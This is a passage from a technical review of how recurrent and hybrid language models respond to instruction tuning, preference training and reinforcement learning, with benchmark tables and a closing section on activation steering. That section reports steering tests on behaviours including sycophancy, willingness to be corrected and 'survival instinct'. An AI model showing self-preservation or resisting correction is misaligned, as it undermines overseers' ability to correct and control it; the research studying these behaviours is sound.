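It also requires two programs to agree on the probability of each token. One generates an answer token by token, updating the recurrent state at each step. The other then computes the probabilities for the whole answer in parallel and adjusts the weights. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent but round differently. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the total for a 10,000-token answer differs by 10, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. If the differences are random, they mostly cancel and the total typically differs by 0.1. Transformers have this problem too, but a recurrent layer also carries rounding errors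 forward in its state.

DPO avoids the mismatch during training because the answers already exist and one program can score them all. A mismatch can still lower the finished model's test scores.

### How closely Olmo Hybrid matches Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid is the most useful model for separating these effects because it closely resembles Olmo 3 7B. Both have 32 layers. In the hybrid, three Gated DeltaNet layers precede each layer of full attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer has more parameters than an attention layer of the same shape, so Merrill and colleagues used 30 heads instead of 32 and made the model slightly narrower. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion, and the two train at about the same speed.

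The hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens and its loss on ordinary web text with 35% fewer. The architecture may not account for all of this reduction because, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*, the team also changed the learning rate decay schedule and used the improved data mix from Olmo 3 32B.

Smaller, more strictly controlled runs support a more modest advantage. The table gives the average bits per byte for models with about 1 billion parameters on test material in mathematics, code and question answering. Lower is better.

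| Architecture | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet | 0.669 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid, Mamba-2 | 0.698 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 0.718 |

Both hybrids have attention in a quarter of their layers, yet the one with Mamba-2 did worse than the Transformer, so the choice of recurrent layer matters at least as much as including attention. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* extrapolates from a series of such runs that a Transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, though it notes that the differences between the fitted curves are not statistically conclusive.

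After pretraining and its follow-up stages, the hybrid led Olmo 3 by 3.8 points on multiple-choice science questions, 2.2 on other multiple-choice questions, 1.5 in code and 0.5 in mathematics. It therefore entered post-training with an advantage in knowledge but almost none in mathematics.

### Scores after each stage of post-training

Merrill and colleagues then applied three stages of the Olmo 3 recipe. Thinking SFT trains on long solutions that show the reasoning before the answer, instruct SFT trains on direct answers without long reasoning, and DPO comes last.

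Both models were trained on the same data in the second and third stages. In the first stage, the hybrid's data also included added examples of calling software tools. The table shows 13 of the 15 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3, thinking SFT | Hybrid, thinking SFT | Olmo 3, instruct SFT | Hybrid, instruct SFT | Olmo 3, DPO | Hybrid, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 80.5 | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
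| PopQA (facts) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 45.8 | 47.0 | 30.0 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 93.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| Omega (mathematics) | 37.8 | 35.1 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
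| HumanEval+ (code) | 88.2 | 86.3 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 65.5 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 30.0 | 31.6 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.9 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

Merrill and colleagues summarize the results as lasting gains in knowledge and a deficit in extended reasoning. The hybrid kept its lead on MMLU through all three stages, but its reasoning deficit varied considerably. The deficit was small after thinking SFT, where a gap of two or three points on AIME is about one of the year's 30 problems. After instruct SFT, the hybrid matched or slightly beat Olmo 3 on all four mathematics tests, and large gaps appeared only after DPO.

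### What preference training added

DPO raised Olmo 3's average score over all 15 benchmarks by 8.0 points and the hybrid's by 5.7. The gap was larger on the four mathematics tests, where the average gains were 13.2 and 3.6 points, and on BBH, where the gains were 18.3 and 10.0.

By contrast, DPO raised the hybrid's score by 30.7 points and Olmo 3's by 21.5 on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a model's replies to everyday requests with those of a reference model. Preference training is mainly meant to produce answers that a judge prefers, and by that standard it worked at least as well on the hybrid as on Olmo 3. The hybrid also gained slightly more than Olmo 3 on all three code benchmarks.

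The mathematics scores probably depend more on how the models answered than on what they knew. Both solved about two thirds of the AIME 2024 problems after thinking SFT, but only 6.7% after learning to answer directly. DPO then recovered part of the loss in Olmo 3 and very little in the hybrid, possibly because it led Olmo 3 to write out more steps again while the hybrid kept its answers short. The average answer length before and after DPO would show whether this happened.

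These are single training runs, so some of the gap may be chance. On AIME, the models differ after DPO by only three or four problems per year, but the hybrid also fell behind on MATH, Omega and BBH, which have far more questions.

### Following instructions and refusing harmful requests

After DPO, the hybrid scored 1.5 points below Olmo 3 on IFEval and 4.0 points above it on IFBench. DPO hardly changed either model's IFEval score. Neither result is a reason to think that a hybrid of this kind is worse at following instructions, but both tests use short prompts, so they do not show whether the model still follows an instruction after a long conversation.

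There is no such comparison for safety. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Instruct DPO* gives the Transformer's average on a set of safety tests as 89.2 after instruct SFT, 90.2 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. The hybrid's card, Ai2's *Olmo Hybrid Instruct DPO 7B*, appears to repeat these figures in its comparison columns and leave the hybrid's own cells empty. In copies of the table that have lost the empty cells, 89.2 and 90.2 are listed under the hybrid's name and look like its own scores.

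The hybrid's other scores cannot replace this missing test, because a model can get better at following instructions and worse on safety tests in the same stage of training. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's IFEval score rose from 82.0 to 85.6, while its safety score fell by almost three points.

### Possible reasons for the reasoning gap

The hybrid was trained to copy answers from stronger models, and Interconnects favours the explanation that those models were unsuitable teachers for it. Merrill and colleagues support this explanation by citing other work in which the strongest teacher did not produce the best student.

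The timing of the gap makes it unlikely that the early data explain all of it. The two SFT stages rely most directly on copying a teacher, and in those stages the hybrid was at most a few points behind in mathematics. Unsuitable answers in the preference pairs could still have held it back during DPO. DPO settings such as β and the learning rate could also have held it back, if values that suited Olmo 3 were wrong for the hybrid.

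Merrill and colleagues also mention the hybrid's different long-context recipe as a possible influence on post-training. That difference would affect every later stage, and should affect reasoning over thousands of tokens most. Yet the thinking version of the hybrid, which writes the longest answers, came within a few points of Olmo 3.

The least compute-intensive way to distinguish between these explanations would be to repeat only the DPO stage on the hybrid with several learning rates and values of β. If any of these settings closed the gap, the cause would be the recipe, not the architecture. If none did, the next step would be to train both models on pairs of answers from a different source.

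### Software settings that changed the scores

The team first had to find settings that gave reliable scores for the hybrid. Its scores fell steeply with two vLLM optimizations switched on: cascade attention, which saves work when several requests begin with the same text, and compilation, which converts the model's operations into a faster form. The team had already switched both off for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, but had not needed to when testing finished models.

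Merrill and colleagues suspect that compilation slightly changes how the software rounds numbers, and that these differences build up in the recurrent state. To check this, they turned compilation back on and stored the state in FP32, and scores recovered to a similar level. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that a 16-bit state can lower scores on long mathematical answers by many points.

A developer could easily mistake a faulty setting of this kind for a weakness of the architecture. With vLLM's usual optimizations, the hybrid would have scored low after a post-training recipe that had worked well on Olmo 3, and the developer might have concluded that hybrids respond badly to instruction tuning. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that remaining software problems could also account for some of the reasoning gap. Such problems are less likely to explain the large gap after DPO, because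 they should have affected the thinking model more.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

Ai2 has not released a version of Olmo Hybrid trained by reinforcement learning, the last stage of the Olmo 3 recipe. This stage raised Olmo 3's AIME 2024 score from 23.5 to 44.3, so comparing the hybrid with the finished Olmo 3 Instruct would greatly overstate the effect of the architecture.

The hybrid's small memory should reduce the compute needed for this stage, and the paper projects a saving for a run of 1,684 steps with 1,024 answers each. But in March 2026, according to Interconnects, training the hybrid by reinforcement learning took more compute than training Olmo 3.

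| Length of answers | Olmo 3, tokens per second | Hybrid, compiled | Hybrid, not compiled | Olmo 3, thousand GPU-hours | Hybrid, not compiled, thousand GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2,164 | 3,077 | 1,565 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 8K | 1,510 | 2,736 | 1,592 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| 16K | 1,690 | 1,876 | 1,495 | 18.2 | 13.1 |
| 32K | 1,247 | 1,422 | 1,066 | 73.8 | 58.9 |

The speeds come from a test on one eight-GPU machine that generated 64 answers at a time. With compilation, the hybrid was faster than Olmo 3 at every length. The team had to turn compilation off to get stable results, and without it the hybrid was slower at three of the four lengths in the table.

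The projected saving comes from memory instead. A batch of 1,024 answers of 32K tokens fits on 64 GPUs with the hybrid but needs 96 with Olmo 3, and the projection multiplies these GPU counts by the running time. But the running times match what 128 GPUs (sixteen of the test machines) would take, so the projection assumes that an answer takes no longer when more answers share a GPU. For the hybrid at 4K tokens, it puts 64 answers on each GPU, compared with 8 in the test. Each answer would almost certainly take longer under that load, so the true saving is probably smaller.

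Software versions may explain the rest of the disagreement. According to the paper's text, the hybrid ran at 654 tokens per second without compilation at 32K tokens, about half Olmo 3's speed, and later changes to vLLM recovered much of the difference. The table's figure of 1,066 presumably includes some of these changes. At 654 tokens per second, the same projection would give about 96,000 GPU-hours for the hybrid, more than for Olmo 3.

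Olmo 3 7B also does not use grouped-query attention, so it needs more memory than it otherwise would. The hybrid would save less memory compared with a Transformer that uses grouped-query attention.

### Reinforcement learning on later hybrids

Interconnects expected the software for Gated DeltaNet models to need another three to six months. In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small hybrid models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The models have four Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer and use no position signals.

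Reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest base model raised its score on MATH-500 from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). The same article reports that this model needs 1.55 GiB of memory for 64K tokens, compared with 7.50 GiB for a same-sized model with attention in every layer. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that even the smallest models in the set improved substantially at mathematics with little compute.

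Small hybrids can therefore gain a lot from reinforcement learning. Olmicro does not show whether they gain as much as Transformers, because Ai2 did not train a Transformer counterpart. Outside researchers cannot easily examine the post-trained models, because the release includes only the base models and not the post-training code (PyTorchKR, *Olmicro*, 2026).

*Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025) includes the missing comparison. Moonshot AI trained a hybrid and a counterpart with full attention in every layer, both on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Three quarters of the hybrid's layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a variant of Gated DeltaNet. The company then trained both models by reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems, algorithm and settings.

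The two models started from similar accuracy, but the hybrid improved faster on the training problems, and its lead widened as training went on. It also improved faster and by more on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, which were not part of the training. The comparison covers only mathematics, and Kimi Linear's developers had an interest in the result because they designed the new layer. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that replacing most attention layers makes a model harder to train for reasoning.

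The contrast with Olmo Hybrid fits the explanation in terms of teachers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers and their scores, so it doesn't matter whether another model's writing style suits it. The two hybrids also differ in size, recurrent layer and pretraining data, so this evidence is only suggestive. Running the final stage of the Olmo 3 recipe on Olmo Hybrid would be a better test. If that closed the gap in mathematics, the copied data would be its most likely cause.

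### Converting a trained Transformer

Developers can also make a hybrid from a trained Transformer, which avoids most of the compute needed for pretraining. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) started with Transformers that could already chat and replaced most of their attention layers with Mamba layers. The projections for queries, keys and values became the starting weights for C, B and the input x, respectively, in the Mamba layers. This works because a Mamba-style layer is closely related to linear attention.

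The team then trained the hybrid to reproduce the original model's output probabilities, a process called distillation, and finished with instruction tuning and DPO. A hybrid that kept a quarter of the attention layers did about as well on chat benchmarks as the original Transformer. The best version, made from Llama 3 8B Instruct, won 29.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length.

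This shows that a hybrid can learn chat behaviour from a Transformer and then be trained successfully with DPO. It is weaker evidence about how a hybrid responds to preference training from the beginning, because the hybrid learned to imitate a model that had already gone through post-training. The comparison also does not show whether less visible behaviour, such as refusals in unusual situations, survives the conversion.

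Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method to reasoning in *M1*. They converted a Llama model with 3 billion parameters into a Mamba hybrid, trained it on solutions written by existing reasoning models and then applied reinforcement learning. On the AIME and MATH benchmarks, M1 matched Transformers of similar size that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It generated answers more than three times as fast as a Transformer of the same size running on vLLM. Given the same amount of time, M1 was more accurate than the Transformer because it could write more solutions to each problem and take the most common result.

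M1's speed shows that Olmo Hybrid's slow generation was a problem with particular software, not with hybrids in general. M1's accuracy is harder to interpret because the Transformers it was compared with had different base models and training data.

All of these models keep some attention layers. The closest equivalent for pure recurrent models is Halloran and colleagues' instruction tuning of Mamba and Pythia, but they did not apply preference training or measure how well the tuned models followed instructions. It is therefore an open question whether DPO or reinforcement learning changes a pure recurrent model as much as a matched Transformer.

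## What developers report about released models

Many released models now contain recurrent layers, but few have a matched Transformer for comparison, as Olmo Hybrid does in Olmo 3. Developers' reports show which post-training methods can be run on these models at full scale. The reports seldom show how much the architecture contributed, because developers use different data, model sizes and recipes, and they rarely publish failed runs.

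### Which open models contain recurrent layers

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the layers of 93 language models released between January and late November 2026. Nearly all are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Twenty-four are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention, and none is purely recurrent. Eight of the hybrids use Gated DeltaNet, seven use Kimi Delta Attention, six use Mamba-2 and three use other designs. At least four of the 24 are further-trained versions of other hybrids on the list.

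The table shows some of the main hybrids. The share of attention leaves out feed-forward layers.

| Model | Developer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | 26% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 | 24% |
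| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 36 Kimi Delta Attention | 12 | 25% |
| Ling 2.5 | Ant Group | 70 Lightning Attention | 10 | 13% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 3.5 Super | NVIDIA | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | 20% |

In some recent hybrids, the attention layers do not attend to every earlier token. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, uses sparse attention, in which a small selection network picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also combine recurrent layers with sparse attention. The memory bounds on pure recurrent models do not apply to K3.1 Pro, because its cache still holds an entry for every token, but the model can retrieve a detail only if the selection network picks the right tokens.

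Developers have moved both toward and away from recurrent layers. Alibaba tried Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next before adopting it for its main series. Marie (2026) notes in *Qwen3.5* that Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, did worse than the older Qwen3 32B. That comparison is weak evidence about recurrence, because Qwen3-Next uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, against 36 trillion for Qwen3. Moonshot kept attention in every layer of its Kimi K2 models, tested a hybrid in the smaller Kimi Linear, and switched its flagship to a hybrid with K3 in July 2026.

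IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers, and IBM reports memory savings of up to 70%. But its Granite 4.1 30B, released in April 2026, has 64 attention layers and no recurrent ones. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi applied instruction tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO) to Falcon-H1 (2025), its parallel hybrid. Raschka's list for 2026 includes no successor to Falcon-H1.

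### Why scores do not isolate the architecture

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same size and layout, but Qwen3.8-27B scored 15 points higher on IFBench when Yao and colleagues tested both with an unquantized state. Training must account for most of that gap, so an equally large gap between a hybrid and a Transformer from different developers would be weak evidence about architecture.

Some developers don't give scores. IBM, for example, says Granite-4.0-H Small, a hybrid with 32 billion parameters, ranks near the top of instruction-following benchmarks, ahead of nearly all open models that are much larger. IBM also doesn't compare the model with a matched Transformer, so its claim shows at most that a hybrid can learn to follow instructions well.

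Kimi K3, a hybrid in which about three quarters of the layers are recurrent, is the strongest evidence that hybrids can come close to the best closed models of July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that it scored 57 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On a test of factual knowledge, K3's hallucination rate was also higher than its predecessor's, at 51% compared with 39%, though its accuracy rose from 33% to 46%. This is not good evidence against the compressed memory, because short factual questions test what a model has stored in its weights, while the recurrent state stores the prompt. K3 is also far larger than the K2 models and was trained differently.

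Moonshot does not separate these influences either. In its release statement, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, it reports 2.5 times as much capability per unit of compute and credits Kimi Delta Attention together with a new way of connecting layers, a faster communication library and other changes. Speed comparisons have the same problem. Raschka points out in *hybrid attention* that Ling 2.5's reported 3.5-fold speed advantage over Kimi K2 reflects the whole model and its software, not Lightning Attention alone.

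### Nemotron 3, stage by stage

NVIDIA has described the post-training of its hybrids over several generations. Before finishing Nemotron-H-8B-Instruct, it pretrained an experimental Transformer and an experimental hybrid on identical data. The two had comparable accuracy, and NVIDIA put both through a multi-stage post-training pipeline. According to *Nemotron-H* (2025), the results were consistent with those of the final hybrid, which was competitive with Llama and Qwen Transformers of similar size. This internal test is better evidence about architecture than the scores of the later models, which come from hybrids alone.

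The pipeline has grown since then:

| Model | Post-training stages, in order |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Instruction tuning; reinforcement learning on many tasks at once; RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Instruction tuning; reinforcement learning with checkable rewards; reinforcement learning on software engineering; RLHF; repair of the draft head |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Instruction tuning in two steps; reinforcement learning with checkable rewards; RLHF; training of specialist teachers; distillation from those teachers |
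| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Instruction tuning; reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the model as NVIDIA's first attempt to scale up reinforcement learning. Earlier Nemotron models had a separate training stage for each kind of task. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined all the tasks in one stage, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that Nano's scores on reasoning and tool-use benchmarks rose steadily throughout it.

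The algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the reward. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest.

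NVIDIA added a correction, called masked importance sampling, for the mismatch between the generating and training programs. It uses the ratio

r = (probability in the training program) / (probability in the generating program)

If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the training program computes 0.10, the ratio r is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. The trainer weights each token by r and ignores tokens whose ratio is too far from 1. Besides recurrent layers, mixture-of-experts layers can also cause this mismatch, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts. NVIDIA's models are both hybrids and mixtures of experts, so the Mamba layers may not be the only reason they need the correction.

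*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives reasons for that model's additional stages, none of which involves the recurrent layers. Software engineering tasks have their own stage because they require long contexts and take much longer to generate, so they would slow down every other task in a shared run. RLHF follows, to improve instruction following, robustness and general conversation quality. The last stage repairs the draft head, a small add-on that predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together.

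NVIDIA's instruction tuning for Nemotron 3.5 Super covered safety, reasoning, chat and tool use. After RLHF, NVIDIA trained specialist teacher models for video, visual tools and alignment, then transferred their skills to one model. In this last step, that model generates its own answers and the teachers score each token. Training on its own answers could avoid the problem suspected in Olmo Hybrid, whose training data came from models with very different behavior.

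*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the finished Super model scored 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, beating Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses about 4.6 times as many parameters per token. Both post-training and earlier training contributed to this result. Before post-training, NVIDIA trained Super to imitate Ultra's base model on a trillion tokens, then trained it on 65.4 billion tokens of software engineering data. To measure the effect of that second step, NVIDIA applied the same experimental instruction tuning to the model from before and after it. The score on a related benchmark rose from 48.4% to 61.8%.

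The same step, which used texts of at most 256,000 tokens, damaged the model's use of very long prompts. The model's RULER score at a million tokens was 33.5 afterward, and another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised it to 81.0. This is a reason for developers to retest long prompts after any substantial further training. The experiment did not include a Transformer, so it does not show whether hybrids lose this ability more easily.

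The clearest adjustment for recurrence is in numerical precision. According to Interconnects, the Olmo Hybrid team followed NVIDIA in evaluating its models with the recurrent state in FP32, although Nemotron 3 Ultra can store it in fewer bits. Otherwise, developers use the same sequence of instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and RLHF as for Transformers.

Other developers can train these hybrids further. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes reinforcement learning on the released model through small LoRA adapters, with no supervised stage. As *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports, training on real software tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. (These figures come from a different version of the benchmark than NVIDIA's 51.78%.)

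BTL-3 is a LoRA adapter that specialises Qwen3.6-27B, a sequential hybrid, for coding and tool use. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, calls its results really strong. The adapter covers the recurrent layers as well as the attention and feed-forward layers, although Borobia and colleagues had advised against adapting recurrent layers in sequential hybrids.

### How MiniMax trained a mostly linear model

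The Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-M1 in June 2025, before most of the hybrids above. M1 has 456 billion parameters and uses one full attention layer after every seven layers of Lightning Attention. Lightning Attention is a form of linear attention with fixed decay rates, whereas Mamba-2's decay rates can vary from token to token.

MiniMax first trained an existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. Lengthening the training texts too quickly made the gradients explode, so the updates to the weights suddenly became enormous. MiniMax attributes this to the model's architecture, saying that Lightning Attention decays at different rates in early and late layers and that the early layers adapted too slowly to keep up with the later ones. It therefore extended the context in four steps, from 32,000 tokens to a million.

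MiniMax then instruction-tuned M1 on long worked solutions, and afterwards trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, software engineering and open-ended questions. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 GPUs and cost $534,700. For an answer of 100,000 tokens, M1 needs about a quarter of the computation of DeepSeek-R1, a Transformer.

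Two problems delayed the reinforcement learning. The first came from a GRPO rule that limits how far a token's probability can move. MiniMax updated the model 16 times on each batch of answers. Here r is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. In a good answer, a token stops contributing to the updates once r exceeds a limit such as 1.2.

Suppose the model wrote "Wait" with a probability of 0.01 and then corrected a mistake. If the first update raises the probability to 0.02, r is 2 and the later updates exclude the token. A common word that goes from 0.90 to 0.91 has an r of 1.01 and stays in. The rule tends to exclude rare words such as "However" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning.

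MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, keeps every token and limits only its weight. Each token contributes

min(r, limit) · A · log π

to the quantity that training increases, where A is the answer's advantage and π is the token's current probability. The weight is treated as a constant when the trainer computes the update. MiniMax found the problem especially pronounced in its hybrid, but CISPO also helped a Qwen2.5 Transformer, which reached the same accuracy in half as many steps as with a rival algorithm. The adapters for Nemotron 3.5 Super were trained with CISPO too, so the method has since moved from one hybrid to another.

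The second problem was a mismatch in numerical precision between training and generation, which stopped rewards from growing. MiniMax traced most of the error to the output layer, which turns the final activations into token probabilities, and fixed the mismatch by running that layer in FP32. Transformers have the same layer, so this failure is weaker evidence against linear attention than a fault in the attention layers would be.

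M1 matched or beat strong open models such as the original DeepSeek-R1. It did worse than the updated R1 in mathematics and coding contests, but about as well or better at using tools and working with long documents. Large-scale reinforcement learning can therefore work on a model with full attention in only an eighth of its layers.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax's next model, M2, has full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a rare public account of a developer abandoning a hybrid design.

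The main reason was a loss of quality that benchmarks had not detected. During the development of M1's predecessor, MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrids looked as good as full attention on four standard tests, including MMLU and MATH. At larger scale, they were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several steps or facts. MiniMax devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not tell whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model.

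MiniMax's finding casts some doubt on every claim that a hybrid "matches" a Transformer on standard benchmarks. But the finding concerned Lightning Attention, and later hybrids mostly use layers that selectively forget or erase information. MiniMax did not publish the scores behind its finding, so outsiders can't check how large the deficit was.

Sun's other reasons were practical. Linear attention had less mature software and a state that was more sensitive to low precision. It was also unclear how to combine it with two common ways of saving time, prefix caching (reusing the stored result of a shared prompt) and speculative decoding (checking several drafted tokens at once). In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka treats these as limits of the implementations of the time. Nemotron 3.5 Super is consistent with that view, since it came out a year later with a built-in draft head and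 improved caching of its recurrent state.

The numbers MiniMax did publish concern a different design. The company took models with full attention, replaced part of it with sliding-window attention, and continued pretraining for up to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives these scores, among others:

| Test | Stage | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER word extraction, 32K tokens | Pretraining | 99.0 | 99.0 |
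| RULER word extraction, 128K tokens | Pretraining | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt (English to the new language) | Pretraining | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| IFBench (instructions) | Instruction tuning | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Instruction tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | Instruction tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service) | Instruction tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |

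The version with sliding windows followed short instructions at least as well after instruction tuning, but learned much less from a very long prompt. A developer who tested only instruction following would have missed this loss. These scores do not show how a recurrent hybrid would have done. Sun also suspects that the conversion method caused the loss, because the attention heads that retrieve information form early in pretraining and change little in later training. A hybrid trained from scratch would not have this problem.

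MiniMax later moved from full attention to sparse attention rather than returning to recurrence. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3*, it needs a twentieth of M2's computation per token at a context length of a million tokens. It achieves this without compressing the keys and values.

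MiniMax's newest model, M4, has sparse attention in all 68 layers. MiniMax still used CISPO for M4's reinforcement learning, which took the equivalent of 20% of the model's pretraining compute. The choice of sparse attention suggests that recurrent layers are not the only way to reduce the compute needed for long answers, which is the usual reason for using them in reinforcement learning. Moonshot and Alibaba faced the same compute demands and chose recurrent layers, so the experience of leading developers does not show which is better.

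### Chat models without attention

Pure recurrent models have gone through much less post-training. The Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon Mamba 7B in 2024 with an instruction-tuned chat version. The 2025 RWKV-7 paper lists the lack of instruction tuning and RLHF as a limitation of its models, the largest of which has 2.9 billion parameters. xLSTM 7B, also from 2025, came out as a base model. None of the three had post-training comparable to the large-scale reinforcement learning used for Nemotron 3 and MiniMax-M1.

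This gap may exist because no one has tried a long post-training run on a pure recurrent model, so it does not show that the methods fail on such models. Interconnects gives several reasons why the first wave of recurrent and hybrid models faded after 2023, including difficult implementations, poor software support and disappointing results at larger sizes. A developer who expects a weaker base model has little reason to pay for a long post-training run.

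### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the architectures of their leading models. In March 2026, Interconnects estimated a roughly 50% chance that one of the three uses recurrent layers, but called this a total guess. Results on how closed models respond to prompting or preference training therefore cannot count as evidence about Transformers or hybrids.

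## Reading and steering the internal state

Developers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs by altering the numbers that pass between its layers. They can read the same numbers to learn what the model has computed before it writes anything. Most of these methods leave the weights unchanged, so they test whether developers can control a recurrent model without retraining it.

Researchers developed the methods for reading and steering a model's internal state on Transformers, but few of these methods require an attention mechanism. Most act on the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Mamba, RWKV and hybrid models also have a residual stream, so researchers can at least apply these methods to them.

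### Steering with the difference between two answers

Contrastive activation addition finds a direction for a behaviour from pairs of opposed answers. For example, a question asks whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks, and the two versions of the prompt end with the letter for "yes" and the letter for "no". Researchers run the model on many such pairs, record one layer's activations at the answer letter, and subtract the averages:

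v = (average with the behaviour) − (average without it)

They then add a multiple of v to the same layer's activations while the model answers new questions. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v = (2, −1), and a multiplier of 1.5 turns an activation of (0, 4) into (3, 2.5). A negative multiplier pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested this on Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They compared Mamba with BTLM-3B, a Transformer pretrained on the same data, and fine-tuned both on the same conversations. The test covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, willingness to be corrected and survival instinct.

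Steering worked best in the middle layers of every model. The largest change was 15 percentage points in Mamba, in the probability of an answer showing survival instinct, and 20 points in BTLM, for hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many behaviours, and sycophancy hardly changed in either model. These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour and multiplier, so they overstate the effect a developer would get by choosing a layer in advance.

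RWKV also responded less to steering than Llama 2 7B Chat on some behaviours, but more predictably. In Llama, increasing the steering strength sometimes reversed the effect. This comparison is weaker evidence about architecture, because the two models differ in pretraining data and Llama had gone through Meta's chat training.

### A second place to steer

A recurrent layer also has a state, and Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to it. They had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than Transformers. State steering worked on both Mamba and RWKV, but combining it with ordinary activation steering usually increased the effect only a little, probably because changing the activations already alters what the layer writes into its state.

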